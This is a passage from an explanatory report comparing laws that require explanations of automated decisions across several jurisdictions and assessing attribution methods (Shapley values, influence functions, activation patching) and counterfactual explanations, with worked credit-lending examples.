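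Before using the system, a business must also describe how it works. Except for some uses in hiring and admissions, the business must also either offer a way to opt out beforehand or provide a human appeal afterwards.

The definition of ADMT excludes many systems because it covers only those that substantially replace human decision-making. A system is excluded if a person knows how to interpret its output, considers that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations also apply only to businesses above thresholds such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue or the personal data of 100,000 consumers or households.

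Borrowers may get little from California's right, even though the regulations list lending. The state's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy, which covers most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. A rejected tenant is likely to benefit more.

### Colorado: a description, and perhaps reasons

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new act drops the old one's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care, and focuses on disclosure.

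The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a deployer to explain a decision that goes against someone if an automated output materially influenced it. Within 30 days of the decision, the deployer must give the person a "plain language description" of the decision and of the part the technology played. It must also explain how to find out the tool's name, its developer and the data it used, and how to exercise the right to correct errors and seek human review. A deployer may withhold trade secrets but must tell the person that it has done so.

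That wording doesn't require a company to give reasons, whereas the 2024 act would have required a statement of the principal reason or reasons for the decision. A company could satisfy the new text, read on its own, by writing that it had turned down a rental application and that a score from an automated system had counted for half of the decision.

Draft rules from the Colorado attorney general's office would restore the requirement to give reasons. The August 2026 version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require companies to give the principal reasons for a decision "with specificity". A company that relied on a score would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. If it inferred something about the person, such as their socioeconomic status from their job history and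 address, it would have to disclose the inference and its basis. A company that couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons would be violating the rules. The draft essentially extends the position in the CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular from credit to jobs, housing, insurance and several other areas.

The draft is less strict about what counts as specific. It accepts "health condition information" as a sufficient reason, though that wouldn't tell a rejected applicant which condition mattered or why. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, makes a similar point in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the October revision of the rules. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer discloses that its records showed four months of relevant experience and that it wanted twelve, the applicant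 can check the records or question the requirement.

Lenders that already send a federal notice under ECOA need not send a second letter, provided the first includes the details Colorado requires about the tool, the data and the person's rights. A refused borrower in Colorado will therefore still get the reasons under federal law. The state law mainly adds a way to check the data and have a person review the decision.

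Business groups object to much of this. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October revision would presume material influence whenever a decision-maker looked at an output about the person and then decided consistently with it, even if the decision-maker reached the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the company can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker examined substantial information independently, and only the company has that evidence.

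Crenshaw also wants the act to exclude tools that apply fixed rules or cut-offs. This would exempt the loan formula, even though it rejects applicants just as a neural network would. Crenshaw makes a stronger argument against the October revision's proposal to make companies disclose scores on request, warning that people could use the scores to work out how a model operates, as they could with detailed counterfactuals. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, pressed for stronger rules at the same stage.

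The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for final rules. Crenshaw reports that the office plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". If the final rules keep the duty to give principal reasons, a company could challenge it on the ground that the statute requires only a description. The office could fairly reply that the same statute directs it to clarify the disclosures so that people receive meaningful information.

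### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could settle much of this by passing a federal law that pre-empts, or displaces, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act for criticism. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration still needs Congress or the courts to override these laws.

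The AI developer xAI had more immediate success when it challenged Colorado's 2024 act. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Colorado replaced the act within weeks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cautioned in May that the pending case might still delay the replacement, but by 20 November Zweifel-Keegan was telling companies to expect both states' rules to take effect on 1 January. Neither state's rules affect the ECOA duty, which is federal.

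### Explanation duties outside the United States and the EU

Quebec's rule comes closest to the American one. Since September 2023, a business that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing of personal information has had to tell the person so, no later than when it communicates the decision. On request, it must disclose the information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision". The person can also put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Unlike the GDPR, Quebec's law also covers minor decisions. But because the decision must be exclusively automated, the rule probably doesn't apply if, for example, an employee at a Quebec credit union seriously considers each application.

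South Korea has two overlapping laws. Since March 2024, its Personal Information Protection Act has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision, and refuse the decision if it seriously affects their rights or duties. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening, whether or not the decision is fully automated. It requires operators to plan for explaining the result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data, but only as far as is technically feasible. A Korean lender could apparently argue that its neural network can't be explained, a defense the CFPB rejected in 2022.

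Brazil's data protection law, in force since 2020, gives people the right to request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, including decisions about their credit profile. The company must provide clear information on the criteria and procedures it used, unless they are trade secrets. If it withholds them for that reason, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination, but the person still doesn't get the criteria.

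Since November 2021, China's Personal Information Protection Law has let people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their interests, and reject a decision made only by automated means. The law doesn't specify what the explanation must contain, and the article granting these rights doesn't by itself make clear whether a company must explain how its system works in general or give the reasons for the particular decision.

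The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then loosened its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, companies may make most significant decisions by automated means alone, provided they tell people about the decisions, let them comment on and contest them, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. People can still request "meaningful information about the logic involved", the same wording the Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. British courts may take that ruling into account, but it does not bind them because it came after the UK left the EU. A refused applicant in London therefore has a good argument for an explanation of their individual case, but is less certain to win than an applicant in Vienna.

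Australia requires much less. From 10 December 2026, Australian Privacy Principle 1.7 applies to organisations that use a computer program to make, or substantially and directly help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Their privacy policies must list the kinds of personal information the programs use and the kinds of decisions involved. Unlike Quebec's law, the principle covers partly automated decisions. But the policy gives everyone the same information, so an applicant refused credit would learn only that the bank uses income and repayment history in its credit decisions.

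| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Content | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: ECOA and Regulation B | Refusal or other adverse action on credit, automated or not | Applicant or borrower | Specific principal reasons | Amendments of 1976 |
| US: FCRA | Adverse action that uses a credit score from a consumer report | Consumer | The score and its key negative factors | July 2011 for the score |
| California ADMT regulations | Significant decision without real human involvement | Consumer, on request | How the system processed their data, its output and how the business used it | 1 January 2027 |
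| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse outcome that automated output materially influenced | Consumer | Description of the decision and the tool's role; draft rules add principal reasons | 1 January 2027 |
| Quebec private-sector privacy act | Exclusively automated decision | Person concerned, on request | Data used, reasons, principal factors and parameters | September 2023 |
| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act | Fully automated decision | Person concerned, on request | Explanation of the decision | March 2024 |
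| South Korea: AI Basic Act | High-impact AI | Person affected | Result, main criteria and outline of training data, where feasible | 22 January 2026 |
| Brazil: data protection law | Solely automated decision that affects a person's interests | Person concerned, on request | Criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets | 2020 |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law | Automated decision with a significant effect | Person concerned, on request | An explanation, contents unspecified | November 2021 |
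| UK GDPR as amended in 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Person concerned | Information about the decision; on request, the logic involved | 5 February 2026 |
| Australian Privacy Principle 1.7 | Program makes or substantially helps make a significant decision | Anyone who reads the privacy policy | Kinds of data and kinds of decisions | 10 December 2026 |

### General logic, reasons in the case, or notice

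Of these texts, ECOA and Quebec's act most clearly require reasons in individual cases. Korea's older law belongs in the same group, as does California's access right, which concerns what the system did with one person's data. Colorado's law will belong there only if the final rules keep the requirement to give principal reasons. The FCRA fits only partly, because it requires reasons for an individual score but not for the decision that follows.

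Brazil's law requires an explanation of general logic, meaning criteria and procedures that could be the same for every applicant. The Korean AI Basic Act requires both the main criteria and an explanation of the result. The British wording can be read as requiring either kind of explanation until a court rules on it, and the Chinese wording is even more open to interpretation. Australia's principle requires only notice, as do Colorado's rules on what deployers must state before a decision and the provisions on notifying job applicants in New York City's law on hiring tools.

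A law's place in this list does not reliably indicate how much an applicant will learn. Quebec's law requires more detail than ECOA, but only on request and if no human took part in the decision. ECOA applies however the lender makes the decision, but the lender can comply with a few words. Even the strictest of these laws lets the lender choose the method for turning a model's output into reasons.

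## The view that attribution methods can supply the required explanations

People who favour attribution methods think lenders and other deployers already have good ones to choose from. Giving the principal reasons in a US refusal letter, or the main elements of a decision under Article 86 of the AI Act, requires ranking the factors in the decision, and attribution methods produce scores to rank them by.

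Zhang and colleagues propose using attribution methods for more than refusal letters. Regulators would use them to find discriminatory inputs and faulty components, and also to trace biased behaviour to the training records behind it, which for a credit model would be particular past loans.

### The same techniques for inputs, data and components

Zhang and colleagues group most attribution methods by which of three techniques they use. Perturbation means changing something and measuring how far the output moves. A gradient is the rate at which the output would move in response to a very small change, and software can calculate it without making the change. Linear approximation means trying many combinations of changes, then fitting a simple weighted sum that predicts the results, with the weights serving as the attribution scores.

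| Technique | Input features | Training data | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Replace an input with its baseline value and run the model again | Delete a record and train the model again | Disable or overwrite a neuron and run the model again |
| Gradient | Calculate how sensitive the output is to each input | Estimate how the parameters would shift without the record | Estimate the effect of overwriting a neuron from the output's sensitivity to it |
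| Linear approximation | Fit a weighted sum to the outputs for many altered inputs (LIME) | Fit one to the outputs of models trained on many subsets of the data (Datamodels) | Fit one to the outputs after disabling many sets of components (COAR) |

Gradients are popular because they take little computation. Perturbing a thousand inputs one at a time takes at least a thousand runs of the model, while one run forwards and one backwards gives the output's sensitivity to all of them. In the loan formula, the gradients are 1 point per thousand of income, −10 per missed payment and 2 per year at the address. To turn these into reasons for one applicant, a lender has to multiply each gradient by the difference between the applicant's value and a baseline value. This is exact for the loan formula, but in a neural network the sensitivity changes between the baseline and the applicant, so the Integrated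 Gradients method adds up its effect in small steps along the way.

Zhang and colleagues expect ideas to carry over from one column of the table to the next. For example, averaging over several noisy runs already makes scores steadier in all three. But the methods also share weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many require too much computation for large models, and that some give different scores when rerun with different random numbers. If a lender used one of these, an applicant who asked for the reasons twice could get different answers.

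### Shapley values

Changing one input at a time gives wrong attributions when inputs affect the score only in combination. Suppose the bank adds a rule to the loan formula that deducts 12 points if an applicant has missed a payment and has spent less than four years at their address. The applicant from the example loses those 12 points. Resetting either the missed payment to zero or the three years to six would remove the whole penalty. A method that tries each change separately would therefore attribute 12 points to each input, or 24 in total, when the penalty was 12.

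Lloyd Shapley solved a version of this problem in 1953, for players who earn something together and need to divide it. Applied to a model, his method starts with the baseline person, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each input. If the missed payment is switched before the years at the address, it triggers no penalty, and switching the years then lowers the score by 12 points. If the years are switched first, switching the missed payment lowers the score by 12. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so each input gets −6, and the two add up to the actual penalty.

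As a formula, with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

Sum over every set S of the other inputs: [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here f(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and an exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before input i. The second is the effect of then switching i.

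For the original loan formula, without the extra penalty, suppose the bank's applicants average an income of 40 thousand, 0.5 missed payments and six years at their address. Their average score is 57. Changing the income to 38 thousand lowers the score to 55, changing the missed payments to one lowers it to 50, and changing the years to three lowers it to 44. The order of these changes doesn't affect the size of each drop, because the formula adds its terms, so the Shapley values are −2, −5 and −6. They sum to −13, the whole gap between 57 and 44. For models like this, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, calculate each value more directly by multiplying the input's weight by the applicant's distance from the average.

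US lenders already have official approval for this kind of comparison. For any scorecard whose points add up, Shapley values give the same figures as the two methods in the CFPB commentary if the comparison group is the same. Probably the best argument for the attribution view is that lenders have long used a form of feature attribution, and Shapley values extend it to models in which inputs interact. But the commentary accepts other methods only if their results are substantially similar, and a neural network has no points per factor against which to check those results.

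Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. The scores must add up to the model's output, an input that is absent from the case must score zero, and if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. The thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) reformulates some of their definitions and proves this theorem formally. Uniqueness is attractive in law because a lender that accepts these properties can't pick whichever method gives the most convenient answer. However, the theorem applies only after someone has decided what an absent input means, so the lender can still choose a convenient baseline. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version, averages the model's output over the possible values of the absent inputs, while other versions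 use the values of a single reference person.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of combinations of switched and unswitched values grows from 8 with three inputs to more than a million with 20. SHAP software usually approximates the Shapley values from a sample of combinations.

LIME, an older method, also works from samples. It makes many altered copies of one case, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each. It then fits a short weighted sum to the outputs, counting copies more heavily the more they resemble the original. LIME's inventors chose that weighting by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee derived a different weighting that makes the same kind of fit produce Shapley values. They showed that with LIME's own choices, the scores may not add up to the output, or an input's score may fall when its contribution has risen.

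### How lenders turn attributions into reason codes

In refusal letters, lenders usually explain their decisions with short standard phrases called reason codes, such as "length of credit history". Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe how to choose these codes when the lender uses a complex model. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure.

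The bank's model predicts the probability that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone above a threshold. The bank picks a reference profile that it would approve, then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the model's predictions for the applicant and the reference among the inputs. The inputs with the largest shares become the reasons in the letter. Nair and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment, because lenders usually build their models on that scale. They rejected LIME because the refused applicant may be far from the approved one, and a simple approximation of the model around one may not be accurate at the other.

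Nair and colleagues tested the procedure on a neural network with ten inputs, trained on simulated credit card customers. The predicted chance of default was 1.6% for the reference profile and 29.4% for one refused applicant, against a threshold of 25%. The length of the applicant's credit history accounted for 59.5% of the gap in log-odds between the two, credit inquiries over the past 12 months for 31.2%, and card inquiries over 24 months for 5.7%. Because the two inquiry inputs overlap so much, the researchers merged them, along with other closely related inputs, and reran the calculation with five groups. Credit history then accounted for 59.4% of the gap and inquiries for 36.2%, so a letter could give the reasons as "length of credit history; number of recent inquiries".

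Merging inputs also avoids testing the model on impossible applicants. If a method changes someone's card balance but not their credit limit or the share of the limit in use, it may run the model on a person who owes 9,000 on a limit of 10,000 and has used only 20% of it. The model's output for such a person means very little. But a merged group is less specific, so someone at the bank still has to decide which reason to state. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a high score for card debt as a whole doesn't show whether the balance is too high or the limit too low.

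Nair and colleagues don't claim that attribution can produce acceptable explanations for every model. They think a credit model should never treat someone as safer for having missed more payments, because no explanation of such a decision would sound reasonable. They built this rule into their network, and it didn't reduce accuracy, at least in this example. The network ranked customers outside the training data by risk slightly better than an unrestricted one did.

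The choice of reference profile is harder to defend. According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly use a profile with the best or nearly the best values, so applicants learn how they differ from an ideal customer. In their example, they used the 75th percentile of each input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a profile that only just qualifies. A refusal letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and such a profile would show applicants where they fell short. It would also match the CFPB's comparison with people who narrowly passed.

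Even this rule leaves room for different answers. Sudjianto, who co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper, and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of their available credit. Using the same model each time, they found that the late payment was the main reason when they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, but card debt was the main reason when they compared the applicant with people who narrowly passed and had more similar payment histories. A lender could defend either comparison, so regulators would do well to ask which one it uses and why.

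Equal splitting can also hide a reason that the applicant needs. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a letter with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Correcting either of the omitted factors would remove the full 4, but if the card figure was wrong, the applicant would not know from the letter to check it.

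Ranking factors by how much fixing each one alone would help isn't a complete solution. If a penalty applies when either of two things is wrong, fixing only one doesn't remove it, so neither would appear in the letter. In the example, a letter with four reasons would include all four factors. The CFPB considers up to four reasons potentially helpful, so a lender could often reduce the problem by giving more than two.

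### Tracing a prediction to training records

An applicant can see from reason codes that missed payments counted, but not why the model learned to penalise them. Someone has to look at the training data to find that out.

Suppose a bank has ten past loans, three of which ended in default, and its model predicts the average default rate, 0.30, for every new applicant. Leave-one-out attribution measures how much each loan contributed to that prediction by deleting the loan, retraining the model, and recording the change. Deleting one of the defaulted loans lowers the prediction to 0.222, because two of the remaining nine loans defaulted, while deleting a repaid loan raises it to 0.333.

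To avoid retraining for every record, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. An influence function calculates what would happen if a record counted slightly less in training, then extends the result to removing it entirely:

Change in parameters ≈ (1 ÷ n) × H⁻¹ × g

Here n is the number of records. The gradient g measures how the error on this record changes with the parameters, and therefore how strongly the record pulls on them. The Hessian H measures how quickly the average error over all the records rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the estimated change smaller where the other records tightly constrain the parameters.

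The bank's model has a single parameter, the prediction of 0.30. If the error on each loan is half the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, then H is 1 and g for a default is 0.30 − 1 = −0.70. With ten loans, the estimated change is −0.07, so the prediction should fall to 0.23. The true figure was 0.222. With thousands of loans, the gap between the estimate and the true figure would be tiny.

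The mathematics fits larger models less well, because it requires a single best set of parameters and a training process that has reached it. Koh and Liang tested a small image-recognition network that met neither condition. They deleted the 100 most influential training images one at a time and resumed training after each deletion. The estimates still had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes.

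One of their experiments closely resembles the investigation that Zhang and colleagues have in mind for regulators. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, and the model began to make mistakes about children. The cause was not obvious from its parameters, since 14 of the 127 inputs had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But when they picked a child the model had got wrong and calculated how much each training patient had influenced that prediction, each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

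This is good evidence that the method can find a few bad records in a large set, but weaker evidence about real investigations, because Koh and Liang had planted the fault and used a fairly simple model. In another test, they gave a random 10% of emails the wrong spam label. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data with less work than checking at random or starting with the emails the model fitted worst.

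Leave-one-out can underestimate the influence of duplicated data. If a language model's training data include two copies of an author's book, deleting one may change almost nothing, even if the book mattered a lot. Data Shapley considers every subset of the training data, as Shapley values do with inputs, but an exact calculation would require training a model on each subset. Zhang and colleagues report running influence functions on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, but this doesn't show that the estimates would settle a copyright claim.

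### Switching off and swapping internal parts

Ablation, the simplest component method, disables part of the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that researchers can do this by setting a neuron's value to zero, its average, a random number, or its value on some other input. The choice of replacement value resembles the choice of baseline in feature attribution, and can affect the result in the same way.

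Activation patching makes a more precise comparison. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some of a model's internal values with values saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the model's internal values at one layer and one word with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the values at that point were enough to change it. If the answer stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

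A regulator could test a credit model on two applicants who differ only in their neighbourhood. If copying the values of a few neurons from one applicant's run into the other's closes most of the gap between their scores, those neurons carry information about the neighbourhood and the model uses it. The developer would then know where in the model to start repairs, which a list of importance scores for the inputs wouldn't show.

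*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that researchers have used patching to locate where language models store facts and to study how bias passes through them. It warns that changing only one place at a time can miss effects that depend on several places together. For one idealised class of interactions, it calculates that single patches can't detect 30% of the independent ways two places could combine, or 71.4% of the ways five places could. A regulator who patched neurons one by one and found nothing would therefore have weak grounds for clearing the model.

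Component attribution wouldn't help much in a refusal letter, because an applicant can't do anything with the fact that a certain neuron lowered their score by nine points. It is better suited to the documentation that providers owe to authorities, or to an inspection after a complaint.

### Scoring ten methods against the AI Act

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) is the most direct attempt to match explanation methods to legal duties. XAI stands for explainable AI, and a model-agnostic method works on any kind of model. The paper selects ten methods that at least 10 of 30 recent surveys covered, and compares them with the duties in Article 11 (documentation), Articles 13 and 14 (information for deployers and overseers) and Article 86 (explanations for affected people).

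They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three groups. Faithfulness includes leaving out irrelevant factors and not missing relevant ones. Robustness means that small changes to a case don't change the explanation much, and that nobody can easily manipulate it. The third group, complexity, covers brevity and level of detail. They then decided how strongly each article demands each property, giving a weight of 1 to a firm requirement, 0.75 to a preference and 0.5 to a partial requirement. The calculation has two steps:

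Group score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ sum of weights, with the ratings rescaled to a maximum of 1

Compliance score = average of the group scores, or 0 if the method suits the wrong kind of explanation

The zero excludes methods that explain only single decisions from Article 11, for example, because documentation has to describe the system as a whole. For Article 86, SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, which average 0.80. It came first under every provision:

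| Provision | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

Anchors searches for a short if-then rule whose conditions are nearly always enough to produce the same output. RuleSHAP uses SHAP scores to build a larger set of rules. A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes with one input. Sovrano and colleagues suggest combining methods, with SHAP as the main evidence in the technical file and simpler rules or decision trees for readers who need a shorter explanation.

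The scores look more exact than they are. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the authors then went through the literature and changed every one, but none came from an experiment. The rankings held when the authors changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but that test didn't vary the ratings, which matter more. If SHAP were rated 3 instead of 5 on the two faithfulness properties that Article 86 requires, its score would fall from 0.80 to 0.67, just behind Anchors. The authors gave it 5 for exact Shapley values and acknowledge that the approximations people normally use can be less faithful.

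The published scores also give a method 0.2 for a property it lacks altogether, because such a method is rated 1 and each rating is divided by five. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score doesn't prove compliance, and they haven't yet tried the framework on systems in use.

Their scoring for Article 86 also leaves out the AI system's role in the decision. SHAP can divide a score of 44 among the model's inputs, but it cannot show whether a loan officer read the applicant's payslips or approved the refusal without checking. A bank would have to get that information from its own records and staff.

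SHAP's lead doesn't rule out other kinds of explanation. DiCE, which searches for small changes that would reverse a decision, doesn't appear among the top three for Article 86, but by the paper's own ratings and formula it scores 0.67, the same as RuleSHAP.

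## The view that a decision is best explained by what would have changed it

A refused applicant can learn what to change without knowing how the model works. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that tells an applicant it refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have offered it at £45,000. Two of the three had argued the same year that the GDPR contained no right to explanation. The paper proposes that organisations give such explanations anyway, for approvals as well as refusals, whether or not a human took part in the decision.

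Proponents of this view think an explanation should help someone understand why a decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a different result. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining how the model works internally. An applicant who learns that an income of £30,000 led to the refusal can check whether that figure is right and judge whether a coming pay rise makes it worth reapplying.

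A counterfactual is also easy to verify. Anyone with access to the model can enter the new value and see whether the decision changes. A method such as LIME relies instead on an approximation of the model, which may be wrong.

### Finding the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by reversing the usual training process. They keep the parameters fixed and adjust the applicant until the prediction changes, looking for the altered applicant x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

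λ × (f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered version x′, and d is the distance between x and x′. λ sets how much weight to give to reaching the target, and the software raises it until the output is close enough to that target. The applicant never sees the model, but the lender has to run it many times.

Measuring distance requires a common scale for things like income and years at an address. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median gap between an applicant's value and the median value:

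d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs of |change in the input| ÷ MAD of the input

This measure tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. They tried it on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would change one student's below-average prediction to an average one. A cruder distance measure raised the student's earlier grade average to 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. The MAD version left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

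*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, which returns several options at once. It penalises distance from the applicant but adds a bonus for options that differ from one another. With two options, the bonus is 1 − s², where s is 1 ÷ (1 + the distance between them). The bonus is 0 for identical options and 0.75 for options one unit apart. Applicants can set limits, such as a maximum income or a list of the inputs they can change. DiCE starts its search from random values, so two nearly identical applicants might get different advice. Sovrano and colleagues gave it the lowest rating for stability, 1 out of 5.

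### Three true answers to one refusal

The bank in the loan example would have approved the applicant if their income had been 44 thousand, if they had lived at their address for six years, or if they had not missed a payment. It would also have accepted a combination, such as an income of 40 thousand and five years at the address. All of these explanations are true, so the bank has to choose which to report.

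Which change counts as smallest depends on the other applicants, because each change is divided by the median absolute deviation (MAD) for that input. Suppose the MAD is 12 thousand for income and two years for time at an address. The extra 6 thousand is then a distance of 0.5 and the extra three years a distance of 1.5, so the bank would report income. At a bank where the MADs are 5 thousand and four years, the distances are 1.2 and 0.75, so the bank would report time at the address to the same applicant. If more than half of applicants have never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments is zero. The formula then can't be used for that input, and the bank has to choose a scale itself.

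Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that a scale of this kind reflects the spread of the training data, not the effort a change would take. If the missed payment never happened, correcting the record would get the applicant the loan now. If it did happen, they have to find another 6 thousand a year or wait three years, and which is easier depends on their job and how soon they need the money.

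The bank has its own interest in which reason it gives. Citing the missed payment may lead to a dispute that its staff must investigate, while citing income might bring the applicant back once they earn more. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender also chooses which loan to explain. It could tell someone how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning that different changes would qualify them for a cheaper one. They want the law to make lenders disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like the one lawyers owe their clients, to act in the applicant's interest.

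With a model this small, the bank should report all three changes, because any of the figures could be wrong and the applicant knows best which ones they can alter. A lender whose model has hundreds of inputs can't report every change.

Counterfactuals can also differ from the principal reasons in a US refusal letter. The refused applicant in the earlier example earned more than the average for people who narrowly passed, so a lender using this comparison wouldn't list income as a reason, even though a higher income would have reversed the decision. According to Barocas and colleagues, principal reasons are meant to show people what counted most against them, while counterfactuals are meant to show what would be enough to succeed.

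*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes a related distinction between necessary and sufficient reasons, and finds that nearly all existing tools produce one family of sufficient reasons. In the loan example, any one of the three changes would be sufficient, so none is necessary. An applicant told only about income could easily conclude that they have no chance below 44 thousand.

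### Changing one thing usually changes others

Suppose the applicant takes the advice about income and moves to another city for a job that pays 44 thousand. Their time at their address resets to zero, and their new score is 50 + 4 − 10 + 0 = 44, the same as before. If they had stayed at their old address for a year and got a raise to 42 thousand, they would have reached 50. The advice was true only if nothing else changed, and the bank didn't tell them to stay at the same address.

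Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that ignoring such links can also make advice too demanding. In their example, a bank lends when someone's salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, for a total of $200,000. The usual method would suggest raising the salary to $100,000 or the savings to $30,000. The example assumes that people save 30% of their salary, so a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the applicant's savings, and the total reaches $225,000.

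Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort, counting its knock-on effects, instead of the altered applicant most similar to the original. In a test on German credit data, the usual method recommended that one 32-year-old man wait six years, while theirs recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which they scored as 42% less effort. Across 50 people whom the model had marked as bad risks, the usual recommendations took on average 39% more effort than theirs with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures depend on a causal model they fitted themselves and on their own measure of effort, which treats a year's wait as equally hard for everyone.

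Wachter and colleagues had anticipated the objection, and replied that accurate causal models are very hard to build and that an important use of counterfactuals is to help people find mistakes in their data. Mistakes don't follow causal links, since a clerk who mistypes a person's income doesn't change how long that person has lived at an address. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to check a decision, but a weak defence of using them as advice. Wachter and colleagues accept that unforeseen causal links may make the advice less useful.

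Some models also penalise people who do more than the advice recommends. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours two to four years in a job over five or more. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who assumes that a counterfactual will still hold when she is two years older, an assumption that may be false for a complex model. Lenders can prevent part of this problem with rules like the one the Wells Fargo researchers built into their network, which ensures that a better payment record never hurts an applicant.

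### Changes that nobody can make

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs within their control. A loan applicant without recourse will be refused for as long as the lender uses the model. Software can exclude impossible changes, such as becoming younger, from its advice, but it has nothing to recommend if every change that would lead to approval is impossible.

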